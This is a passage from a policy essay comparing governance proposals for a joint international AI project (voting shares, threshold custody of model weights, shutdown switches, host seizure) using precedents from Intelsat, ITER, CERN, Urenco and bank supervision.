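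*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, similar to the F-35 programme. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country, and a mix of equal votes and votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank. All three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions itself after informing or consulting its allies.

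Other designs leave the United States out. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution for European countries and Canada. A board of government representatives would make the main decisions, with advice from two boards of independent experts. The Mission Alignment Board would check that the work serves the institution's purpose, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would audit safety and advise on releasing models. The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues is designed for similar members but leaves most of the rules to the founders.

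Leicht (2026) wrote *The Moonshot* just after the American order against Fable 5. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost $500 billion over four years, including up to $300 billion for computing, $65 billion for staff and $80 billion to keep the support of voters and industries. A company with powerful founders would run the project, and a senior politician from each country would link it to the governments.

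| | Forethought | Belfield | Petropoulos and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders including the US; others may buy shares | The US, allies and companies | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Mid-sized powers | EU, Canada, Australia; others later |
| Money | Members and investors buy equity | A pilot, then larger stages | €30–35 billion over three years | Shared, with no total | $500 billion over four years |
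| Voting | By equity, with 52% for the US | The US decides | Partly by investment | Left to the founders | No formula |
| Sites | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | The US | A secure centre and several computing hubs | A few core sites | Several countries |
| Custody of weights | Six of nine founders must agree to unlock them | Central, or copies for licensed bodies in each country | Open, licensed or hosted, depending on the risk | Left to the founders | No rule |
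| Power to stop | Shutdown switches for founders | The US; allies may withdraw | The governments' board, for major steps | No rule | No rule |

Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year, roughly ten times as much as the CERN for AI. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed the CERN for AI in early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a strong model with modest resources, and they hoped new methods would help latecomers. Leicht thinks a project that stays behind the frontier is not worth having, because countries that can buy American models do not need it and countries cut off from those models need something better. Costs have risen since 2025, which favours Leicht's estimate. Higher costs also make votes more important, since finance ministers will not want to hand over tens of billions without a say in how the project spends them.

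### Intelsat and voting by investment

Intelsat began in 1964 as a partnership of the United States, western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the American government could have built the system alone, but wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that other countries would welcome. The government secured the agreement within two years of passing the necessary law, and the first satellite was launched the following spring.

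Each member's votes equalled its share of the investment, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave the United States a 61% share. Western European members had 30.5% in total, including 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%.

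The United States could win a vote on ordinary matters by itself. On fourteen important matters, including budgets and large contracts, the winning side needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. Canada, Australia and Japan together had too few points to make up that difference, so the United States needed some European support. If members had not agreed on certain budgets, contracts or launches after sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of those three countries. The United States had insisted on including the three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

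New members reduced the existing members' shares, but the treaty limited newcomers' combined share to 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. The members seldom needed these rules because they made most decisions unanimously.

The United States also had influence through Comsat, an American company created by Congress, which cast the American votes and managed the system. Comsat drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose the contractors, though the members had to approve contracts above $500,000. Members received the inventions from the joint contracts without paying royalties, but the treaty made an exception for rockets, so Europeans could learn to build satellites and still need an American rocket to launch them. An AI project might likewise share its models while one member kept control of the chips.

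European governments accepted these terms because the treaty promised a new negotiation later, when they expected to be stronger. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Major decisions needed the support of either at least four members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, however few votes those supporters had. The United States and two allies could therefore no longer block everyone else. Comsat also lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

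Forethought borrows the idea of temporary terms in its draft treaty, which would last until five years after the project achieves AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. Waiting helped Intelsat's smaller members because their own industries were catching up. In an AI project, the new negotiation would begin after the most important decisions had been made, when the United States might no longer need its partners' chips or researchers. Those partners would do better if the first treaty specified a lower American share and the date it takes effect.

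### What 52% of the votes would mean

In Forethought's plan, the United States would receive 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be offered for sale to new members and companies. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

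When the project opens, the United States could win a two-thirds vote alone. Nobody will have bought the 23% of shares left for sale, so the United States would hold 52 of the 77 shares with owners, or 67.5%. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote, so selling shares to them would not change this. The two-thirds rule would constrain the United States from the start only if the treaty counted unsold and non-voting shares in the total.

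The allies' real protection is that six of the nine founders must agree. The five English-speaking founders could not reach six without at least one of the chip countries, and either group could block a decision. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes, not the founders' separate approval. If negotiators adopted that text unchanged, the American government could make major decisions alone.

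The plan also treats starting a training run and setting the yearly budget as ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone. Intelsat's smaller members had more say over spending. A safety policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes, could limit training, but the same problem with counting the shares would apply to it.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose weighting votes only partly by investment, but give no formula. If half the votes were shared equally among 33 countries and the other half in proportion to contributions, a country that paid 20% of the budget would have 11.5% of the votes, and one that paid 1% would have 2%. Any three countries that each paid 20% could together block a two-thirds majority, which would protect large contributors.

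### Joint custody by threshold

Votes matter little if one member can copy the model and ignore the result. Under joint custody, no member can use, copy or release the weights alone. The project encrypts the weights, and a set number of members (k out of n) must cooperate to unlock them.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the proposal, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. For example, if any two of five members should be able to recover a key, and the key is 7, a computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives each member a different point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can use their points to draw the line and find the 7, but one member alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three members, the computer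 uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers, and members would divide the short key rather than the much larger file of weights.

Choosing k involves a trade-off. Suppose there are five members, and each would consent to a justified use of the model with probability 0.9 and join in misuse with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the probability that exactly j of them agree is the number of ways to choose j members out of five, multiplied by pʲ(1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, where p is the probability that each member agrees. Adding these probabilities for every j from k to five gives the first two columns of results.

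| Members who must agree | Justified use goes ahead | Misuse goes ahead | Misuse goes ahead if three members always act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.9% | 10% |

Requiring all five members to approve would block two in five justified uses. Requiring four would allow most of them and still make misuse very unlikely, so four looks like the best choice if the members really are independent.

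The members probably would not decide independently. Several might depend on the same ally for their defence, as Belfield notes of the East Asian countries and the United States. The last column assumes that three of the five always follow one leader. With a threshold of three, that leader's own restraint is then the only protection. With a threshold of four, one of the two other members must still agree, but misuse is about forty times as likely as it would be if all five decided independently. When choosing a threshold, founders should therefore count groups of countries that are likely to act together.

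Members can also make the same mistake for the same reason. If all five rely on one safety report and the developer has misread its test results, requiring five consents is hardly safer than requiring one. Some members would need their own evaluators for the threshold to guard against such errors.

### Starting and stopping

Stopping a project should require fewer members than starting it. A wrongful pause usually wastes some time and money, but no one can recall a released or stolen model. Suppose each of the five members has a 0.6 probability of recognising a real danger and voting to stop, and a 0.05 probability of voting to stop without good reason.

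| Members needed to stop | Real danger stopped | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 23% |
| 2 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.003% |

If the project used a threshold of four for both purposes, it would stop only a third of real dangers. A threshold of two would stop most of them but would also cause an occasional false alarm.

If approval expires, a single voting rule can require many votes to continue a training run but few to stop it. Suppose four of a project's five members must approve a run every week. Any two members can then stop it by not renewing their approval. If the members approved the run once and permanently, it would continue even if they later disagreed about it.

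Weekly renewal would bring more false alarms. If the chance of a wrongful stop is 2.3% each week, a project should expect about one a year, which is tolerable if each stop loses a week of work. The greater risk is that two members refuse to renew until they get a laboratory or a contract. Limiting how long two members can pause the work would weaken that threat. For example, two members might be able to pause it for a month, while a longer pause would need a third. By then the other members would have had time to examine the evidence, so they should be more likely to support a longer pause if the danger is real.

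Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to the shutdown switches but does not specify how many must act together. That threshold could safely be low for a switch that only pauses the computers, but it should be higher for one that destroys them, because a mistake could cost billions and might lead to a serious conflict between the members.

### Defection and separate American offers

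Leicht expects the American government to try to break up a coalition that excludes the United States. Washington could offer one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably refuse, so the proposed coalition starts with the EU, Canada and Australia. The members would commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and a country that left early would lose its equity.

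Suppose a member promises $100 billion and expects its share of the finished company to be worth $110 billion. If it leaves before paying anything, it saves $100 billion and gives up the $110 billion share, so an American offer worth slightly more than $10 billion would be enough to persuade it to leave. If it has already deposited $60 billion that it cannot recover, leaving saves only $40 billion, and the offer would have to exceed $70 billion.

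The deposit works less well when the project is in trouble. If the expected value of the share falls to $40 billion, the member gains nothing by staying and would leave for a small offer. The other members would at least keep its $60 billion. Under Intelsat's milder version of this rule, a member could leave on three months' notice but still owed its part of the costs of contracts the consortium had already signed.

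Precommitment can also weaken oversight, because members lose leverage over safety once they have paid. Belfield proposes that members fund a pilot first and then decide every one to two years whether to fund the next generation of computers. Members could refuse at each decision, though the United States could also try to tempt them away each time. The founders could combine the two approaches by paying into a fund that does not refund members who leave. Managers could spend the money only as each stage passes an independent safety review.

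If the United States joined the project, it could still bargain with the other members separately. Under Forethought's proposed rules, it would need support from only five of the eight other founders for a major decision, and it could offer each of them chips or trade concessions. Forethought therefore advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

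### Seizure by the host

The members of Belfield's proposed project could not stop the host government if it sent in its police or army, which is the hardest test of shared control. All the computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and an ally's only remedy would be to leave. Belfield acknowledges that Britain and Canada lost access to the atomic bomb after contributing to the wartime project to build it. The arrangement should keep out foreign spies well, but it leaves the allies dependent on American promises.

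Forethought's divided key protects the weights only in storage. As with any encrypted model, a host government that seized a running data centre might be able to copy the unlocked weights. Secure chips could make this harder, but they would have to withstand a government with physical access and plenty of time.

Shutdown switches have a similar weakness. If a switch works by sending a command, the host can cut the cable before the command arrives. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive new permission from enough members would be safer, although a broken cable would then halt the work too.

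Forethought acknowledges in the notes to its plan that the United States might reject switches that let other founders destroy chips on its territory. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the US government took over its half of the data centres, the other founders could retaliate by destroying the rest of the chips, but they could not stop it from keeping half the computing power and perhaps the model.

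Designs without the United States need similar protection. Leicht would spread the computers over several countries, which reduces the damage one host could do to the project's work but does not protect the weights if every large site has a copy. Petropoulos and colleagues would concentrate sensitive research in one secure centre, whose host would have the same opportunity as the American government in Belfield's plan. They would also license the weights of some models to companies, which creates more copies for a departing member to keep.

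### Slow decisions

All five designs are meant to avoid the long disputes that delayed JET and ITER, usually by giving managers or one large member wide freedom to make decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the executive director run the institution from day to day and ask governments only about strategy. They worry that governments would otherwise favour projects that help their own industries. Leicht would give the company's founders even more freedom.

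A project can combine fast management with strong safety rules if its members make only a few decisions jointly. They need to decide on very large training runs, new uses with serious risks and any release of the weights, but they do not have to vote on salaries or routine experiments.

Intelsat's sixty-day rule would suit an AI project's budgets and building contracts, where delay wastes money. It would be dangerous for release decisions, because a government that wanted to publish a risky model could wait until it needed fewer votes. If members cannot agree on whether to release a model, it should remain unreleased.

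### Whether a treaty should come first

Some advocates of an international treaty on AI object to joint projects. They argue that governments are most likely to agree on a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, and that this would do little for safety and might add another competitor. They think a project that merged the leading developers and paused dangerous work would help much more but is unlikely. They consider weak enforcement a bigger problem for safety than a lack of research. They want governments to ban the most dangerous practices first and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

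Forethought replies that members of a coalition are likely to demand checks because each fears losing power to the others. Belfield adds that a government in a coalition would have to explain a risky plan to its partners, who could ask for evidence, whereas a national project could keep the plan secret. Both arguments are plausible, but Intelsat's history supports them only in part. Its smaller members won limits on American power, but these covered budgets and contracts rather than safety, and the strongest came only after nine years.

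The reply also depends on the project's design. Suspicious partners can improve safety in Forethought's plan because they would hold parts of the key, whereas in Belfield's they could only complain or leave. Leicht's coalition would be under such pressure to catch up that its members might fear falling behind more than they fear one another. A laboratory of this kind could still train government experts to judge other developers' models, but Britain's AI Security Institute does that without building a frontier model.

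The most important safety measure in Forethought's plan is its ban on training above 10²⁷ operations without approval. At the rates assumed earlier, a large European gigafactory would need more than nine months to reach that limit, so the ban would affect few developers and inspectors would have a manageable number of sites to watch. The ban would also slow a race between members, which a joint laboratory alone would not do. The American government may be unwilling to accept the ban without a project that it largely controls, which is the best argument for negotiating the two together. But governments could agree on the limit first, before settling who hosts the laboratory or how many votes each gets.

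## Safety oversight in earlier shared projects

The members of a joint AI project would have to decide whether any outsider could inspect the work and order it to stop. Three older projects handled this differently. At ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, a French regulator must approve the central step of construction, and in 2022 it refused. CERN is largely immune from national law, and its own physicists assessed the most extreme fears about its largest collider. At Urenco, a uranium enrichment company founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, any of the three governments could veto an export, but carelessness at one laboratory exposed the secrets of all three.

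### ITER under French law

International organisations normally have immunity from the law of their host country, so that the host has no more power over them than the other members do. Courts cannot hear cases against them, and the host's officials may not enter their premises without consent. Grammatico-Vidal notes in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that this immunity is absolute unless the organisation expressly gives it up.

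ITER's founding treaty, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), requires the organisation to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, workers' health and the environment. It also bars the organisation from using its immunities to escape that duty. France, the host state, is not itself a party because Euratom, the European atomic energy community, signed for Europe. ITER and the French government therefore made a separate agreement in 2007 on how French inspectors would work at the site.

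These terms put ITER under stricter law than some national machines. Tore Supra, a smaller French fusion experiment, came under industrial environmental law instead of nuclear law, as JET did in Britain. This was probably because of the amount of radioactive material and had little to do with ownership, so a purely French reactor of ITER's size would presumably have needed the same licence. Pooling did not strengthen the regulator in this case, but it would have made the regulator much weaker without the clause on national law.

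### The hold on assembly

A hold point is a stage of construction that the operator may not pass without the regulator's approval. In 2013 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN (part of a larger body called ASNR since 2025), set one at the assembly of the ITER reactor. The reactor's core is a ring-shaped steel vessel made of nine sectors. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, ITER's head of safety, Perrier (2022), writes that ITER considers welding the first two sectors together irreversible.

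ITER asked for permission in February 2021. ASN (2022) refused on 25 January 2022, a week before the end of the year it had to examine the request. It had several objections:

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum its designers had allowed for.
- ITER's radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for materials that become radioactive during operation.
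- The shielding design was unfinished. More shielding would mean more weight, and ITER had not shown that the foundations could carry the final load. The concrete base had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two vessel sectors had the wrong dimensions, so nobody could be sure that the planned methods of welding them and checking the welds would work.

In 2014 ASN let ITER pour the concrete under the reactor on condition that it prove, before installing the equipment, that the structure could bear the weight. ASN enforced that condition eight years later with its refusal. It recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and asked for a complete new file. Until then, it urged ITER to avoid any work on the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse.

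Alain Bécoulet, ITER's head of engineering, expected approval by early autumn, according to Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (2022). He thought ITER had caused some of its own trouble by giving the regulator a very detailed model while the design was still changing, and said it was considering "modifying slightly our level of communication and commitment". An awkward side effect of strict supervision is that an operator that suffers for what it discloses has a reason to disclose less.

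The approval did not come that autumn. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* describes the halt as brief, but ASNR reported that the vessel still needed authorisation at the end of 2025 and that ITER planned to apply in 2026. ITER has meanwhile been lowering sectors into the reactor pit, a step it can reverse. Hochwarth (2026) reports in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* that six of the nine sectors were in place by 28 July 2026 and that about 30 months of welding remain.

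ITER and the regulator have also been revising the rules. In April 2026 ASNR exempted the vessel from French and European requirements for pressure equipment, as ITER had requested in March 2025 (ASNR, 2026). Regulators had based the vessel's classification as pressure equipment on ordinary nuclear reactors, where pressure is the main load, but in ITER's vessel the electromagnetic forces are far larger. ASNR will still supervise the vessel's design, manufacture and condition (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026), so the change seems to correct a rule that did not fit.

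ITER's second request is harder to judge. It has had difficulty proving that the machine will be safe throughout its life, and wants to prove this one phase at a time, using what it learns in each phase to justify the next. That way, it would not need to provide evidence that nobody can have yet. But by the later phases the members will have spent tens of billions of euros, and a refusal will be much more painful than it was in 2022.

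The regulator inspects as well as approves. In March 2023 ASN found that someone had falsified the qualifications of some welders, according to Scientific American's *World’s Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. ITER banned the welders' supplier from the site. ASNR carried out five inspections in 2025 and was still dissatisfied with how ITER recorded its checks and handled deviations from the design.

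### Defective parts from member countries

ITER's engineers had to repair two kinds of component. One was the thermal shields, which stand between the vessel and the very cold magnets. In tests in December 2021, the engineers found leaks in the shields' cooling pipes. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues explain in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that chlorides left on the metal had helped cracks grow. By September 2022 the engineers had found shallower cracks in other pipes, and ITER decided to replace all the pipes, about 23 km in total.

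The edges of the first vessel sectors were also out of position, which left too little room for some of the automatic welding tools. Physics Today attributed this to damage during shipping from South Korea, while ITER traced it to the factory welding of each sector. ITER's explanation fits the remedies better, since Noh and colleagues recommend cutting the edges to their final shape only at the end of manufacture.

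ITER had known about the misalignment since 2020, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023), but still lowered the first sector into the pit in May 2022, planning to repair it there. The cracked pipes ended that plan. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* reports ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, as saying that the assembled module now had to be removed because it had to be taken apart to reach the pipes.

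BNN Bloomberg's *World's biggest nuclear fusion project faces delays as component cracks* names the South Korean suppliers of both defective components as SFA Engineering and Hyundai Heavy Industries. ITER had not hired these firms, because its members mostly contribute finished parts instead of money, and each member's own agency places the contracts. A project coordinator quoted in the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* described ITER and these agencies as partners "without a typical client/supplier relationship".

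This arrangement could make defects harder to correct. ITER's managers cannot simply withhold payment from a factory that another government has hired, or give the work to a competitor. In the *2014 ITER Annual Report*, a new director-general wrote that the system left the seven agencies responsible for procurement, and that ITER needed a new organisation to manage it. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported that relations with the agencies were already poor and that a management review had called ITER's leadership "weak". In-kind supply also lets governments treat a fault as somebody else's. When the head of the American ITER office told Congress about the repairs in 2023, she pointed out that the parts had not come from the United States.

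Yet members did move work and pass on lessons. SciTechDaily reports that South Korea took over two vessel sectors from the EU in 2016, adding to the two it already had. The European sectors were still in the factory when the Korean faults were discovered. Fusion for Energy's *Procurement of the Main Vessel* (2022) records that, at the French regulator's request, the EU's agency told its Italian contractors to take extra steps against distortion during welding. This added about €1.1 million to a €331 million contract. Correcting the same kind of fault after delivery took ITER years and required new portable milling machines.

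In-kind supply therefore probably delayed repairs by weakening ITER's control over its suppliers, though nobody has measured by how much. A national customer can also accept bad parts, and catching faults at the factory seems to have mattered more than the supplier's nationality. The arrangement did not weaken the regulator, because French law treats ITER as the sole operator. ASN needed only to refuse permission to ITER, which then had to deal with the Korean and Italian suppliers.

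### What the hold cost

In 2024 ITER's managers delayed the start of operation from 2025 to 2034, although the machine will be more complete by then than the old plan required. They also delayed experiments with the real fuel, deuterium and tritium, from 2035 to 2039. Barabaschi put the extra cost at €5 billion. According to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*, the EU's auditors later estimated Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, a rise of €4.2 billion.

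The regulator seems to have caused little of the delay. Documents that Scientific American obtained through a lawsuit show that in November 2021, two months before ASN's refusal, ITER already expected to be 17 months late. By June 2022 the estimate was 35 months, mostly because of late components and the pandemic, and it did not yet include the defects. Noh and colleagues expected dismantling the first module to add about three years. ITER could not have welded the sectors while it was repairing them, so most of the hold overlapped with delays that would have happened anyway. Redesigning the shielding also has a cost, which ITER has not published.

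The pipes would have been extremely difficult to reach once the reactor was complete. Engineers confirmed the wider cracking in September 2022, and Bécoulet had hoped to begin assembly that November. The engineers would probably have stopped in time without the regulator, ASN, though with only weeks to spare. ASN's hold gave them more margin for error than their own schedule allowed.

ITER's spokesman, Laban Coblentz, complained of "excessive conservatism". A regulator in ASN's position could be too strict, because an accident would mainly harm people in France, while foreign governments pay for much of the delay. In the earlier example of a shared AI facility, the expected harm is 100/(1 + s) billion euros, where s is safety spending in billions, and the jointly best s is 9. If the host bears 90% of the harm but pays only 20% of the safety bill, it minimises 0.2s + 90/(1 + s) and chooses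 an s of about 20. Spending and harm then total about 25 billion euros, slightly worse than the 24 billion when the host spent too little.

Coblentz's complaint is therefore reasonable in principle, but it does not fit the 2022 letter very well. Most of ASN's objections concerned calculations that ITER had not finished or had based on an outdated design, which any competent regulator would have wanted to see. Barabaschi, who has led ITER since October 2022, has taken a different approach from his predecessors. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) lists renewed trust with the regulator among the reforms that put the project back on schedule.

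### CERN's immunity

CERN's accelerators run under the border between France and Switzerland. According to Forkel-Wirth (2016), CERN has immunities meant to keep any one member from influencing it directly, and it made separate agreements on radiation with its two hosts. The French authorities treated the largest accelerators much like nuclear installations, while the Swiss health office supervised the Swiss side under different rules. CERN came to see this divided supervision as unworkable because the machines were technically a single system.

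France, Switzerland and CERN signed a common agreement in November 2010 after about 18 months of negotiation. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) describes it as a formal framework in which French and Swiss authorities can monitor safety while recognising CERN's special status. The agreement came into force in September 2011 (Swiss Federal Council, French Government and CERN, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française*, 2010).

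The agreement closed a gap in oversight that pooling had created, since a national accelerator would have had one regulator from the start. But it rests on cooperation between CERN and its hosts, whereas ITER's treaty subjects the whole organisation to French safety law. Regulators therefore probably have less power to stop work at CERN than at a French or Swiss laboratory. This may matter little for ordinary radiation, because the authorities can measure what leaves the site themselves.

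### Physicists and the risk of a collider disaster

Before CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, some critics feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Radiation inspectors could not measure these risks. Opponents brought cases in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights, but neither court stopped the collider.

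CERN had asked five physicists to assess these dangers, four of them from its own theory group. In their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that hit the atmosphere. Over the Earth's history, cosmic rays have caused about 100,000 times as many collisions at or above the LHC's energy as the whole LHC programme would, without destroying the planet. A committee of outside physicists that advises CERN endorsed the conclusion.

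One good objection to the cosmic ray argument is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC, where the beams collide head-on, might be slow enough for the Earth to capture. Giddings and Mangano answered this objection the same year in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, and astronomers have observed some that are billions of years old. If the danger were real, those stars should have disappeared.

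Other critics objected to the way physicists decided how much risk was acceptable. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, examined earlier collider reviews in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004). One review had offered reassurance by showing that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that bound still allows an expected loss of 120 lives, not counting future generations. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

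Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, pointed to a problem with any very small estimate: the argument behind it may be wrong. If A means that the argument is sound, the chance of a disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in 10 million to the risk, a hundred times the original estimate. Rechecking the argument would reduce the risk estimate far more than refining its calculation.

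CERN's defenders could reply that only particle physicists understood the question well enough to answer it, and that they had published their reasoning for anyone to check. The argument from old stars is also hard to dismiss as self-serving, because it uses astronomical observations that have nothing to do with CERN. The case is strong, and because it rests on separate lines of evidence, a single mistake is less likely to undermine it. The LHC's safe operation since then is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to observe it.

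The safety review's procedure was flawed, even though its answer was good. CERN chose the reviewers, most of whom depended on it for their careers, and nobody outside CERN could have delayed the collider if the review had been poor. A national laboratory might have done no better, since the American government's collider at Brookhaven also relied on a review by physicists. Sharing the project among countries mattered mainly because CERN's legal immunity made it even harder for an ordinary court to intervene.

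An AI laboratory that assessed itself in this way would have a weaker defence than CERN's. CERN could point to stars that have survived billions of years of natural collisions more energetic than its own, but the laboratory would have no comparable natural evidence that its models were safe.

### Urenco and the stolen centrifuges

Urenco grew out of the Treaty of Almelo (1970). The three partner governments wanted to enrich uranium for power stations in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter atoms. Centrifuges can also produce uranium for bombs. A Joint Committee of the three governments oversaw security, safeguards and exports, and had to decide unanimously.

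Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at an Amsterdam engineering laboratory, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating documents on an advanced German centrifuge into Dutch. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions of Khan, and the laboratory moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. Khan left for Pakistan that December with the knowledge to build centrifuges and a list of companies that made the parts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

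International inspectors could do little to prevent this kind of theft because they checked for missing uranium, not copied drawings. Protection depended on the Dutch authorities and on a subcontractor that gave Khan more access than his clearance justified. Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister at the time of the theft, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him, which, if true, would make the CIA partly responsible for the weak protection.

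Khan could have stolen centrifuge secrets from a purely Dutch programme too, since the Netherlands had its own designs before the treaty. Pakistan's first model closely followed one of them. Its more powerful successor followed the German machine, whose drawings were in the Netherlands because the partners were comparing designs. Pooling therefore led to the loss of German as well as Dutch technology, and Germany had no say over who worked in an Amsterdam laboratory.

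### The Dutch veto on Brazil

A few years later the Netherlands was the most cautious partner. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil nuclear reactors, and Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for them. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its military government wanted to master the whole fuel cycle. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a country can separate from the used fuel and make into a bomb.

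The Dutch parliament wanted stricter guarantees than Britain and Germany had been ready to accept, in particular that any separated plutonium would be stored under international supervision. The Joint Committee had to decide unanimously, so the Dutch government could hold up the supply. In 1978, after long negotiations and a large protest at Almelo, the partners agreed to attach a condition on plutonium storage.

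Germany acting alone would probably have supplied Brazil on easier terms, so sharing the company strengthened export control in this case. The practical benefit is uncertain because the condition was never seriously tested. Brazil's nuclear programme ran so late that the first of the German reactors did not start until 2000, two years after Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Netherlands was Urenco's weak point in 1975 but its strictest member in 1978, because different people were making the decisions. Members of parliament debated the Brazilian contract and could block it, while Khan's access depended on a manager and a few security officials who faced no such scrutiny. Public scandal does not explain the change, since the Khan affair came to light only in 1979. Germany and Britain could veto exports, but this gave them no way to detect the problem in Amsterdam.

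### Supervisors of the same banks

With so few shared projects, it is hard to separate a supervisor's effect from everything else. American banking comes much closer to an experiment. Many state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who apply the same rules and take turns examining the bank every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that does not depend on how well the bank is doing.

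Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when a federal supervisor was in charge. In states where supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received.

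The study found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and that some had fewer resources. It found no evidence that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. They may have been lenient because a strict rating can reduce lending in the state immediately, whereas national deposit insurance covers much of the cost if the bank later fails.

The euro area made a similar change in November 2014, when the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest banks and national authorities kept the smaller ones. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared loans to the same firm from centrally and nationally supervised banks. The centrally supervised banks had to hold more capital against the same borrower. National supervisors had favoured their larger banks, and the change removed much of that advantage.

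Central supervision also had costs. The central supervisor knew less about the banks, and their risk models became less informative. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that national authorities still supervised, and firms that depended on the more strictly supervised banks lost sales and employed fewer people. The comparison is less reliable than the American one because size determined which banks came under central supervision, and large banks may have been changing for other reasons.

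### Rivers downstream

Bank supervisors can be lenient without intending to harm a neighbour. In *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, Sigman (2005) looked for a more direct problem, a state letting its pollution flow into the next one. Under the US Clean Water Act, a state can take over issuing and enforcing permits from the federal government. States did so at different times, which let Sigman compare water quality at the same monitoring station before and after the state upstream took control.

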